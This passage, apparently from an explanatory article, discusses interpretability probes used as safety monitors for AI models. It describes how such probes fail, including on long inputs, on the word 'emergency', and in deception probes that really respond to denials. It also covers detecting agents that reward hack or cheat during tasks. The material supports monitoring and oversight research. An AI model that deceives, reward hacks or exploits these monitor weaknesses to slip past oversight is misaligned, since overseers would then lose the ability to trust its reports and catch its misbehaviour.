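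Several of the same researchers defend this approach more generally in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In it, Smith, Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe their move from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. On this view, a monitor that catches more attacks with the same resources is progress even if nobody can explain why it works.

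The disadvantage is that a developer who doesn't know what a probe responds to can't easily predict when it will fail. Developers could have predicted the failure on long inputs from the formula for an average, but not the failure involving the word "emergency". Deception probes that turned out to respond to denials had also done well on their first tests. A developer therefore has to keep checking a live probe against new conversations, including some it didn't flag, because the flagged ones can't show what it misses.

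Goodfire's title says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than that a probe can detect it. Detection is enough for stopping an agent in the middle of a task, but not for explaining why it misbehaved. To find out whether the agent cheated because it represented its action as cheating, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the agent still cheated.
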